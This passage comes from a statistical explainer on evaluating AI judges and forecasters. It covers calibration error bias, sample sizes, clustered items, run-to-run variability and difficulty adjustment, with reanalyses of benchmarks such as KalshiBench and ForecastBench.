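| 40% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 10 points |

Testers weight each gap by its bin's share of the answers, which is a quarter here, so the ECE is (10 + 20 + 0 + 10)/4 = 10 points, or 0.10. When a bin contains several probabilities, testers use the average probability.

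An ECE of 0.10 is about what a perfectly calibrated judge would get on this test, where its expected ECE is 0.108. Even if each answer given a 20% chance of being good really has that chance, ten such answers will often include one or three good ones instead of two. By the binomial formula, the average gap between the stated probability and the share of good answers is 9.7 points in the 20% and 80% bins and 12.0 points in the 40% and 60% bins.

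### Why small tests inflate the ECE

The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a bin that is too high by luck can't cancel one that is too low. In a bin of m items with true frequency p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). On a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, of a standard deviation. With B equally full bins and n items in total, m is n/B, and a calibrated judge's expected ECE is

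0.8 × √(B/n) × (average of √(p(1 − p)) across the bins)

For probabilities spread evenly over ten bins, the last factor is about 0.395 and the whole expression is just under 1/√n. With 15 bins, the whole expression would be 22% higher.

The expected ECE is much lower if most probabilities lie near 0 or 1. Outcomes vary less there, and the items fill fewer bins.

| Items | Calibrated judge, probabilities spread evenly | Calibrated judge, half below 10% and half above 90% |
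|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| 300 | 0.057 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

A team can't correct a measured ECE by subtracting these numbers, because the bias shrinks as the true error grows. Suppose a bin holds ten answers, each with a 50% chance of being good. If the judge also says 50%, the true gap is zero, but the average measured gap is 0.12. If the judge says 70%, the average measured gap is 0.21, close to the true 0.20, because chance rarely reverses the direction of a gap that large. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using simulations based on real image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so the ECE is least reliable for the judges a team would most like to use.

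### Reading KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel asked each model for an answer and its probability that the outcome would be "yes", then sorted the probabilities into ten equal-width bins.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.120. Its probabilities were well spread, with 16 to 42 questions in every bin. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same spread would average 0.058 on this test and score above about 0.08 only one time in twenty, so luck alone doesn't explain Claude's 0.120. Nel compares the models with human superforecasters, whose ECE is given as roughly 0.03 to 0.05, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually have a higher ECE than that on 300 questions.

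The standard error of each model's ECE is roughly 0.03, so the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.284), Qwen3-235B (0.297) and Kimi-K2 (0.298) are too close to rank. Claude leads every other model by at least 0.16, which is about four standard errors of the difference. GPT-5.2 trails the next-worst model by about 0.10, which is a little over two.

But much of GPT-5.2's 0.395 probably comes from how the test was scored. The model answered "no" 231 times, and in at least 230 of those answers it reported a probability of 50% or more for "yes". It seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes". The scoring rule then counted a correct "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of something that didn't happen.

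Other figures in the paper support this. The paper lists an accuracy of 33.7% for GPT-5.2's top bin, but the bin counts show that this is the share of questions that resolved "yes". A separate table gives an error rate of 27.7% for GPT-5.2's answers with more than 90% confidence, so about 72% of them were right.

| Model | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Of these, given at least 50% for "yes" | Average confidence minus accuracy |
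|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | at least 14 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | at least 161 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | at least 108 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | at least 141 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | at least 230 | 14.8 points |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The last column counts a 30% probability of "yes" as 70% confidence in "no". Counted this way, GPT-5.2 is still overconfident, by 15 points on average, but no longer stands out. The four models below Claude in the ranking differ by at most 6.6 points in this column, and the standard error of a difference is about 4 points. These data don't support Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

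The paper also reports that only Claude beat a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Claude's Brier score was 0.227, against 0.241 for the base rate. The standard error of that 0.014 difference could be as high as 0.016 by MacKay's bound, so the lead could easily be luck.

### Subtracting the noise

The bias is easier to remove from squared gaps than from absolute ones. In a bin of m items with true frequency p, the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus p(1 − p)/m, the variance of the observed frequency. Meteorologists therefore subtract an estimate of that variance, f(1 − f)/(m − 1), where f is the observed frequency.

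In Claude's bins on KalshiBench, the average squared gap, weighted by the number of questions in each bin, is 0.0198. Subtracting the noise correction of 0.0072 leaves 0.0125, so more than a third of the squared gap was noise. The typical gap, which is the square root of the average, falls from 0.141 to 0.112.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that estimating the squared calibration error to within half its true value with the uncorrected method takes a number of items proportional to B, the number of bins. The corrected method needs a number proportional to √B, because the remaining errors in different bins partly cancel. Going from 10 bins to 100 therefore requires about 10 times as many items without the correction and about 3 times as many with it, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

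The corrected estimate can be negative when a judge is nearly calibrated, which is awkward to report. The correction is also designed for squared gaps. Kumar and colleagues offer a version for the ordinary ECE that works well in their experiments, but they don't prove how many items it needs.

Binning can also make the error look too small. If a judge is 10 points too high in one half of a bin and 10 points too low in the other, the bin as a whole looks calibrated. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 images. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice that with more bins. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides more of the real error, and the correction can't recover the hidden part.

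Roelofs and colleagues therefore chose the number of bins from the data. Their method puts equal numbers of items in each bin and adds bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. They used this method and the standard ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. Their method identified the best one for seven classifiers, compared with three for the standard ECE. It was less biased than the subtraction method for miscalibrated models but more biased for perfectly calibrated ones. Both did better with equally full bins than with bins of equal width, which can leave almost all the items in the top bin when a model is usually confident.

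### The same noise in the Brier decomposition

The reliability term of the Brier score is an average squared gap, so it has the same upward bias. Resolution is also too high on small samples, because luck spreads out the observed frequencies in the groups. Merkle and Hartman warn that the decomposition is biased in this way. Bröcker (2012) and Ferro and Fricker (2012) give corrections.

Let V be the sum of p(1 − p) over all the groups and v the average of p(1 − p) over all the items. For fixed groups, the expected errors are

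reliability: + V/n

resolution: + (V − v)/n

uncertainty: − v/n

Because resolution is subtracted, the errors cancel, and the total Brier score is unbiased.

Suppose a judge assigns each of 100 answers one of ten probabilities at random, and half the answers are good. Its true resolution is zero, but its measured resolution will average 9 × 0.25/100 = 0.0225, which a tester could mistake for a little skill. With 1,000 answers, the average falls to about 0.002.

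Judge C, the realistic example from the first section, had a reliability of 0.01 and a resolution of 0.04 on 100 answers. It used only two probabilities, so the corrections are small. Reliability falls to about 0.006 and resolution to about 0.038. If it had split its answers over ten probabilities, the corrections would be much larger.

### Testing for miscalibration

Instead of correcting the ECE, a team can simulate how large it would be if the judge were calibrated. The simulation draws each outcome at random using the judge's stated probability, computes the ECE, and repeats this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the simulated values are at least as high as the real one, the judge is probably miscalibrated. This method accounts for the number of items, the bins and the spread of probabilities. The 40-answer example above would not come close to significance, since its ECE of 0.10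 is below the 0.108 expected from a calibrated judge.

In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) developed a more powerful test along these lines. It computes the corrected squared error with several different numbers of bins, compares each result with what a calibrated model would produce, and reports miscalibration if any result is too high. Coarse bins are good at detecting broad overconfidence, and fine bins can detect errors that change direction over a short range.

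Any such test has to assume that the true frequency changes fairly smoothly as the stated probability rises. Lee and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, no test can reliably detect miscalibration from a finite sample, because the errors could alternate too quickly for any set of bins to reveal.

Even with good methods, detecting small calibration errors takes a lot of data. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 items. With fewer than 500 items, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable.

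A test aimed at one kind of error can need fewer items. In those simulations, the model's probabilities were either all too high or all too low. Comparing the average probability with the overall share of positive outcomes would detect the same 2-point error with about 3,900 items, at 80% power. But that comparison can't detect errors that cancel out. Afrin and Shihab give the example of a judge that assigns a probability of 25% to half the answers and 75% to the rest, when the true frequencies are the other way round. The average is right, but every probability is off by 50 points.

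Spiegelhalter's z, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986, looks for overconfidence without using bins. A calibrated judge should have an average Brier score equal to the average of q(1 − q), where q is the stated probability. With X equal to 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the test statistic is

z = Σ (X − q)(1 − 2q) / √( Σ (1 − 2q)² q(1 − q) )

A z-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 90% chance of being correct and the other half a 10% chance, but the true frequencies are 80% and 20%. About 86 items would give 80% power to detect this miscalibration. If the true frequencies were 85% and 15%, it would take about 320.

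Claude's expected Brier score on KalshiBench was about 0.174 and its actual score was 0.227, which gives a z of about 5. That is strong evidence of miscalibration, although some of it may come from the "no" answers with high probabilities of "yes". The test can also miss miscalibration. The factor 1 − 2q is positive when q is below 50% and negative when it is above, so if a judge's probabilities are evenly spread and all too high by the same amount, the errors cancel and z stays near zero.

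### Calibration slope and intercept

Instead of measuring a gap in every bin, a tester can fit a simple curve to all the items at once:

log odds of a good answer = a + b × (log odds of the stated probability)

Here b is the calibration slope and a is the intercept. A calibrated judge has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, answers that the judge gives a 90% chance of being good are good 75% of the time, and answers it gives a 99% chance are good 91% of the time. The statistician David Cox described a test based on this curve in 1958.

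The slope needs fewer items than a full set of bins because it assumes a particular shape of error. The number depends on how widely the probabilities are spread. For a judge that is in fact calibrated,

n = 1 / (SE² × V × W)

where SE is the standard error wanted for the slope, V is now the average of q(1 − q) over the items, and W is the variance of the log odds, with each item weighted by q(1 − q).

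For probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, V is 1/6 and W is 1.29. A 95% interval that extends 0.15 either side of the slope requires a standard error of 0.0765, which takes about 790 items. With 100 items, the interval extends 0.42 either side, so a slope of 1 would be hard to distinguish from one of 0.6.

If a judge's probabilities all fall between 80% and 95%, estimating the slope with the same precision would take more than 10,000 items, because the probabilities vary so little. Such a test could still measure the average gap, which may be all that matters if the judge never gives probabilities outside that range.

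### What medical researchers do

Researchers who test clinical risk models have the most developed rules for this problem. These models estimate a patient's chance of an event such as death or a blood clot. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They recommend samples with at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. A common version of the rule also sets a minimum of 100 patients without the event.

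Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that such rules are only a starting point because they ignore the spread of a model's probabilities. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model for covid-19 patients, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients given a 90% risk, the estimated event frequency ranged from about 60% to 100%, so a reader who saw only one study could easily conclude that the model was badly overconfident.

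Riley and colleagues instead propose calculating the sample size separately for each measure. Researchers first estimate how common the event is, how well the model discriminates and how its probabilities are distributed, usually from the study that developed the model. They then choose how narrow each confidence interval should be and recruit enough patients for the measure that needs the most. When information about the probabilities is lacking, Riley and colleagues suggest a pilot study.

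For the covid-19 model, measuring the AUC to within 0.05 takes 347 patients. Measuring the calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949 patients, with 408 events, and the slope formula above gives the same number. Measuring the slope to within 0.10 would take 2,137 patients but make the calibration curves only slightly more stable, so Riley and colleagues consider 949 a sensible target.

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found an even larger difference for a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg:

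| Measure | Precision | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | within 0.05 | 385 | 85 |
| Calibration slope | within 0.10 | 2,430 | 531 |

With 100 events, the interval for the slope would extend about 0.23 either side of the estimate. In another of Snell and colleagues' simulations, the model's probabilities were all close together, and the interval extended more than 0.5 either side even with about 500 events.

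The method applies directly to AI judges, with good or bad answers in place of events. For a pilot, the team can run the judge on thousands of unlabelled answers to see how its probabilities are spread. It needs gold labels only for the test itself.

### Tests of AI judges' confidence

Most tests of AI judges' confidence use fewer items than the clinical calculations would suggest. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one that contained a subtle error. The judges chose an answer from each pair and stated their confidence in the choice.

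A calibrated judge whose confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100% would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 350 pairs. Every judge's ECE was well above that, from 0.118 to 0.742. The worst, Mistral-Nemo, was right on only 20% of the pairs, and a few dozen pairs would have been enough to show that it was overconfident.

The ranking at the top is less certain. Qwen3-235B had an ECE of 0.1178 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.1207, a difference of 0.003, but each score has a standard error of around 0.02. When Tian and colleagues used bins that adapt to the data, the order reversed, and DeepSeek-R1 also had the better Brier score.

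A judge's measured calibration also depends on how researchers obtain its confidence. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.39 when it stated its confidence as a number, 0.47 when its confidence was the share of ten repeated answers that agreed, and 0.45 when its confidence came from the probabilities it assigned to each choice. A claim about a judge's calibration therefore applies only to the method used to obtain its confidence.

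*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) makes a comparison that is easier to support. An AI verifier checks the individual claims in a scientific answer, and the share that pass serves as its confidence that the main claim is correct. On the same 958 items, the study reports an ECE of 0.093 for the verifier and 0.139 for the confidence stated by the models that wrote the answers. A calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.03 or less on that many items, and the difference of 0.046 between the two scores is probably too large to be luck.

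*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) avoids having to choose bins by using the Kuiper metric, which sorts the items by stated probability and keeps a running total of outcome minus probability. The score is the distance between the highest and lowest points of that total, divided by the number of items. It is still biased upward, so a calibrated judge with evenly spread probabilities would score about 0.06 on 100 items.

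*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two of the models beat the human tester. The Brier score has no upward bias, but it mixes calibration with discrimination. Also, 200 questions are few for ranking 15 models. If two models' probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points, a lead of less than about 0.03 in Brier score could be luck.

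Most of the noise in all these tests comes from the outcomes. An answer with a 70% chance of being good turns out either good or bad, so a single item is weak evidence of whether 70% was right. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this noise by generating short texts from templates with known probabilities, so testers can compare each stated probability directly with the true one. However, a model that is calibrated on these texts may not be calibrated on real answers.

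Afrin and Shihab ran the smallest tests here, studying 13 judges on eight kinds of task with 40 items each. They set aside some items for adjusting the judges, which left 24 for each test. Even with only four bins, a calibrated judge with evenly spread probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.13 on 24 items. They therefore treat ECE as a secondary measure and interpret it only in aggregate.

They also derived a method for showing, with a formal guarantee, that a judge's calibration error on a new task exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 10 points, the method detected almost none of the violations at 512 labels and only 13% at 1,024. It needs so many labels partly because it makes no assumptions about the distribution of scores and covers several ways of adjusting the judge at once.

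Improving the probabilities took far fewer labels. Temperature scaling divides a judge's log odds by one number, fitted to labelled items. With 16 labels from the new task, it reduced the average Brier score by 0.171. It made the score worse in 9% of cases, compared with 13% when the labels came from a different task, but the intervals around the two percentages overlap heavily.

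## What if the items are related or uneven in difficulty?

Nearly all the sample sizes so far assume independent items, but real test sets often break this assumption. A team may write ten versions of each question, ask the judge about ten points in the same answer, or run the judge on every item several times.

The original version of ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well AI models predict real events, had many related items. Each question built from a dataset, such as whether protests in Niger will increase, required forecasts for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The benchmark also paired questions and required a probability for each of the four combinations of outcomes. Two dataset questions and their pairing therefore produced 48 forecasts, 16 for the separate questions and 32 for the pair, all dependent on the same two data series.

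### The design effect

Suppose a test has n items, grouped into families of m items each. Any two verdicts from the same family have a correlation of ρ, and verdicts from different families are unrelated. Each verdict has variance v = p(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. A family has m verdicts and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρv, so the number right in one family has variance

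mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up the n/m families and dividing by n² gives the variance of the judge's score:

(v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent items. The second is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 300 items in 30 families of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 between results within a family, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 items are about as informative as 81 independent ones. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the 95% interval is ±8.7 points instead of ±4.5. At this correlation, the judge's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 22 points across families.

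The same 300 items can be worth far more or far less, depending on how the team divides them:

| Families | Items in each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.7 | 81 |
| 10 | 30 | 9.7 | 31 |
| 3 | 100 | 30.7 | 10 |

Adding items to existing families soon stops helping, because the effective sample size stays below the number of families divided by ρ, however large the families get. With 30 families, that limit is 100. Adding new families raises the limit.

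Families of uneven size lower the effective number of items further. The formula then uses Σm²/n in place of m, summing over the families. A test with one family of 155 items and 29 families of 5 also has 300 items in 30 families, but they count as only about 12 independent items.

### Clustered standard errors

Testers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can calculate a standard error without it. They subtract the judge's average score from its score on each item, add up these differences within each family, and square each family's total. The clustered standard error is

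(1/n) × √(sum of the squared family totals)

If a judge's right and wrong verdicts are well mixed within families, the differences mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the judge gets whole families right or wrong, the differences add up and the result is larger. To compare two judges on the same items, testers apply the formula to the difference between the judges' scores on each item.

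Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column follows from the ratio between them.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
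| MGSM (school maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but less than half the effective sample size, because it has about 16 questions per passage. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Its design effect implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, close to the 0.3 in the example above.

The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few families, because it estimates the variance from the family totals, and five families provide only five. If the families are equal in size and their average scores follow a bell curve, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors either side of the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy about 85% of the time with 5 families, 92% with 13 and 94% with 30.

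In this simple case, testers can bring the coverage back to 95% by multiplying the standard error by √(k/(k − 1)), where k is the number of families, and replacing 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution. The larger value allows for uncertainty in the standard error, and is 2.78 for 5 families and 2.18 for 13.

### 1,800 verdicts on 13 questions

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of short science answers. The test used 15 questions, each with a checklist of ten points and 14 answers. For each point, the judge decided whether the answer contained it. Zhu built each answer from a random selection of the ten points, often filling the gaps with similar but irrelevant or wrong statements, so the gold labels were known in advance.

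The judge returned usable verdicts on 180 answers to 13 of the questions, or 1,800 verdicts in all. It made 85 errors, an error rate of 4.72%. The width of the interval depends on what the tester treats as independent:

| Treated as independent | Number | 95% interval for the error rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 1,800 | 3.7% to 5.7% | 1,800 |
| Answers | 180 | 3.5% to 5.9% | about 1,150 |
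| Questions | 13 | 2.6% to 6.9% | about 375 |

The last interval is Zhu's, and the second uses Zhu's figure of 0.063 for the average correlation between errors on the same answer. Grouping the verdicts by answer misses most of the correlation between errors, because all the answers to a question share one checklist. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors, and five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25.

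The design effect implies a correlation of only about 0.03 between two verdicts on the same question. With about 138 verdicts per question, that was enough to reduce 1,800 verdicts to the equivalent of 375 independent ones. More answers to the same 13 questions could never have raised the effective sample size above about 470. Correcting for having only 13 families would also widen Zhu's interval to roughly 2.2% to 7.2%.

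These intervals leave out the 30 answers on which the judge's output was unusable. Those failures were also clustered, since two questions lost all 14 of their answers. If every missing verdict counted as an error, the error rate would be 18.3%.

### Running the judge again

Most AI judges have some randomness, so the same judge can give the same item different verdicts on different runs. Let B be the variance between items, which comes from some items getting higher scores than others on average, and W the variance between runs on the same item. If a team runs the judge K times on each of n items, its average score has variance

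B/n + W/(nK)

More runs reduce only the second term.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this randomness in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks in ten categories, such as writing, coding and maths. It picked the answer it judged better 50 times per task, with the order of the answers randomized, and scored each answer from 1 to 10 on 50 separate runs. Yagubyan paired answers of similar quality, which makes the choices harder than in many real tests.

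On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices on a task differed from its most common choice for that task. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had a rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

Differences between tasks accounted for 55.3% of the variance in the 1-to-10 scores, and differences between runs on the same task accounted for the other 44.7%. Repeated runs of a task therefore behave like related items with a correlation of 0.553. At 50 runs per task, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.553, or about 28.

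| Runs per task | Total runs on 29 tasks | Number of tasks, run once each, that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 58 | 37 |
| 5 | 145 | 45 |
| 11 | 319 | 49 |
| 50 | 1,450 | 52 |

Fifty runs on each of 29 tasks measure the judge's average score about as well as one run on each of 52 tasks. Even unlimited runs on the same 29 tasks would measure it no better than one run on each of 52.

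Repeats can still be worthwhile because runs are cheap and gold labels often aren't. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per item is

√( (W/B) × (cost of an item / cost of a run) )

If labelling an item costs 100 times as much as a run, and the variance splits as in Yagubyan's data, this gives about nine runs per item. The team would then need about 40% fewer labelled items than with one run per item.

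Averaging over runs measures how accurate a single run is, while taking a majority vote creates a new judge with its own accuracy. Yagubyan found that one run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable tasks, it took a majority of 15 runs to reach 90% agreement.

But the majority verdict over 50 runs is only the answer the judge gives most often, and it may be wrong. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks. On the other seven, more runs would make us more certain of each judge's usual verdict without showing which was right. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which repeating a single prompt would not reveal.

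### Turning the randomness down

A team can make a judge more consistent by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. At temperature zero, the share of choices that differed from the most common one fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get a more precise score. Suppose a judge's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across items. The variance between items (B) is then 1/12 and the average variance within an item (W) is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the judge always gives its likelier verdict, so each item is always right or always wrong. W falls to zero, but B rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and the team can no longer reduce it by repeating runs.

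Changing the temperature can also change the judge's accuracy. If its chance of being right varies evenly across items from a third to 100%, its average accuracy is 67% at the normal setting and 75% at temperature zero. A team that plans to use the judge at temperature zero should test it at that setting.

For judges that give a verdict without reasoning first, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct verdict instead of a sampled verdict. This removes the variance between runs, so each item needs only one run.

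### Uneven difficulty doesn't widen the interval

The formula for the standard error of an accuracy score holds whether or not the items are equally hard. Suppose half of all items are hard, and a judge is always right on the easy ones and right 60% of the time on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%. If testers draw items at random, each verdict has an 80% chance of being right and a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the same as if the judge had an 80% chance on every item.

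Of that 0.16, luck within each kind of item contributes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, and the difference between easy and hard items contributes the other 0.04. Testers can remove the 0.04 by making exactly half the test hard instead of leaving the mix to chance. One hundred items chosen this way measure accuracy as precisely as 133 chosen at random. This works only if testers know how common each kind of item is in real use.

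Difficulty does matter when judges take different tests. If 80% of the items in another test are hard, the same judge's expected score falls to 68%. If both tests are large, a judge that scores 72% on the harder test is probably better than one that scores 80% on the first. Forecasters face the same problem. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that people's expertise scores can depend on which events they choose to forecast.

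The effect can be large. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) splits the variance in seven AI models' Brier scores on individual questions. The question accounted for 85.2% of the variance, the model for 0.5%, and everything else for 14.3%. With these shares, detecting a typical difference between two models with 80% power would take about 1,560 questions per model if they answered separate sets, but only about 225 if they answered the same questions, because the effect of the question would cancel. Both numbers are rough because seven models are too few to measure the 0.5% well, a caveat also given in the paper.

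A few kinds of question can also dominate an average. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests 24 models on events in simulated worlds. In its set of 300 questions with numerical answers, three families made up only 82 of the questions, about a quarter, but produced 58% of the total raw error. Right-or-wrong verdicts reduce this problem because no item can lower a score by more than one point.

Items that every judge gets right don't help rank the judges, but leaving those items out changes the accuracy scores. If every judge gets the same 70 of 100 items right, a judge that makes six mistakes scores 94% on the full test but 80% on the other 30 items.

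### A reliability score that depends on the items

Some measures of a judge depend heavily on the choice of items, even when the judge's error rate stays the same. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which was designed for school exams. It measures how consistently the questions rank the pupils, and higher is better. For an AI judge, the answers it grades replace the pupils, and the checklist points replace the questions. KR-20 is a tempting way to assess a judge because it requires no gold labels, which saves money.

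On Zhu's 180 answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 using the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 using the gold labels. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same KR-20 as one that made 85 errors.

Zhu then simulated a judge with the same 4.72% error rate on different sets of answers. When every answer was expected to contain half the checklist points, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When the expected share ranged from 10% to 90%, it averaged 0.68. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, so it has to be low when they hardly differ.

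A worse judge can even look slightly more reliable. In the simulation, a judge with a 20% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.457 on the widest range of answers, while one with a 10% error rate had 0.451 on a narrower range. Zhu criticizes an earlier study for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability depends partly on which samples the judge scored. A judge's correlation with human scores also depends on the samples, and is usually higher on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers than on answers of similar quality.

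### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench has to compare models that answered different questions, because it releases new ones every two weeks and new models keep arriving. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjustment it uses:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

A Brier score of 0.20 is good on a hard question and bad on an easy one. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the average adjusted score to an index, 100 × (1 − √score). A forecaster with an adjusted score of 0.25 gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

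Adjusting for difficulty requires an estimate of how hard each question is. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger use the market's own Brier score as that estimate for questions taken from prediction markets. For questions built from datasets, they use a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and random error, and estimates the forecaster and question numbers together.

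A small example shows how this works. Forecaster A answered a hard question and a medium one, and forecaster B answered the medium question and an easy one:

| Question | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.30 | not answered | 0.325 |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Easy | not answered | 0.05 | 0.025 |

B looks much better on the raw averages, with 0.125 to A's 0.225 (lower is better). But A did better by 0.05 on the one question they both answered. Under the model's assumption that A would have had the same advantage on the other two, the adjusted averages are 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B.

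The comparison depends entirely on that one shared question. In practice, two forecasters may share none. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. Bastani and colleagues say that comparing them relies entirely on extrapolation through models that came in between, and that a ranking is less certain when forecasters share fewer questions. Good Judgment makes the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

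Each link in such a chain adds error. If three independent links each have a standard error of 0.01, the comparison between the two ends has a standard error of 0.017. Bastani and colleagues also found that estimating a model's performance reliably takes around 50 days of predictions, so they wait that long before adding a model to the leaderboard.

The model's main assumption is that one forecaster's advantage over another is the same on every question. If that is false, more data can't fix the problem. Suppose A and B are equally skilled, and each beats a third forecaster by 0.05 on easy questions and 0.15 on hard ones. If A answers only hard questions, B answers only easy ones and the third forecaster answers both, the adjustment will make A look better than B by 0.10.

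The market-based adjustment doesn't depend on shared questions in this way, but it rewards copying. A model that repeats the current market price gets exactly the average difficulty as its adjusted score, regardless of its own ability to forecast the question. Bastani and colleagues found that several models nearly copied the market when their prompts included market forecasts. GPT-4.5's predictions correlated at 0.994 with the forecasts in its prompt.

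A team that regularly replaces the items in its own test can use the same approach by keeping some old items in each new version. The number of shared items then limits the precision. If two judges share 100 items and exactly one judge is right on 10 of them, the team can measure the gap in the judges' accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. With only those two judges, adding items that just one of them sees would not make the estimate more precise.

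### Item response theory

Item response theory also gives each judge and each item its own number, but it uses a curve in place of a simple sum. Psychologists developed it for exams in which pupils answer different questions. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a judge gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the judge's skill and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of being right. The slope, a, controls how quickly that chance rises with skill. Textbooks call this slope the item's discrimination, which is different from a judge's discrimination.

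The formula also gives the information an item provides about a judge's skill, which is a²P(1 − P). The standard error of the skill estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. An item provides the most information when the judge has an even chance of getting it right, and very little when the judge is almost sure to get it right.

| Kind of item | Chance of being right | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
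|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched, slope 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 44 |
| Easy, slope 1 | 95% | 0.0475 | 234 |
| Well matched, slope 2 | 50% | 1 | 11 |

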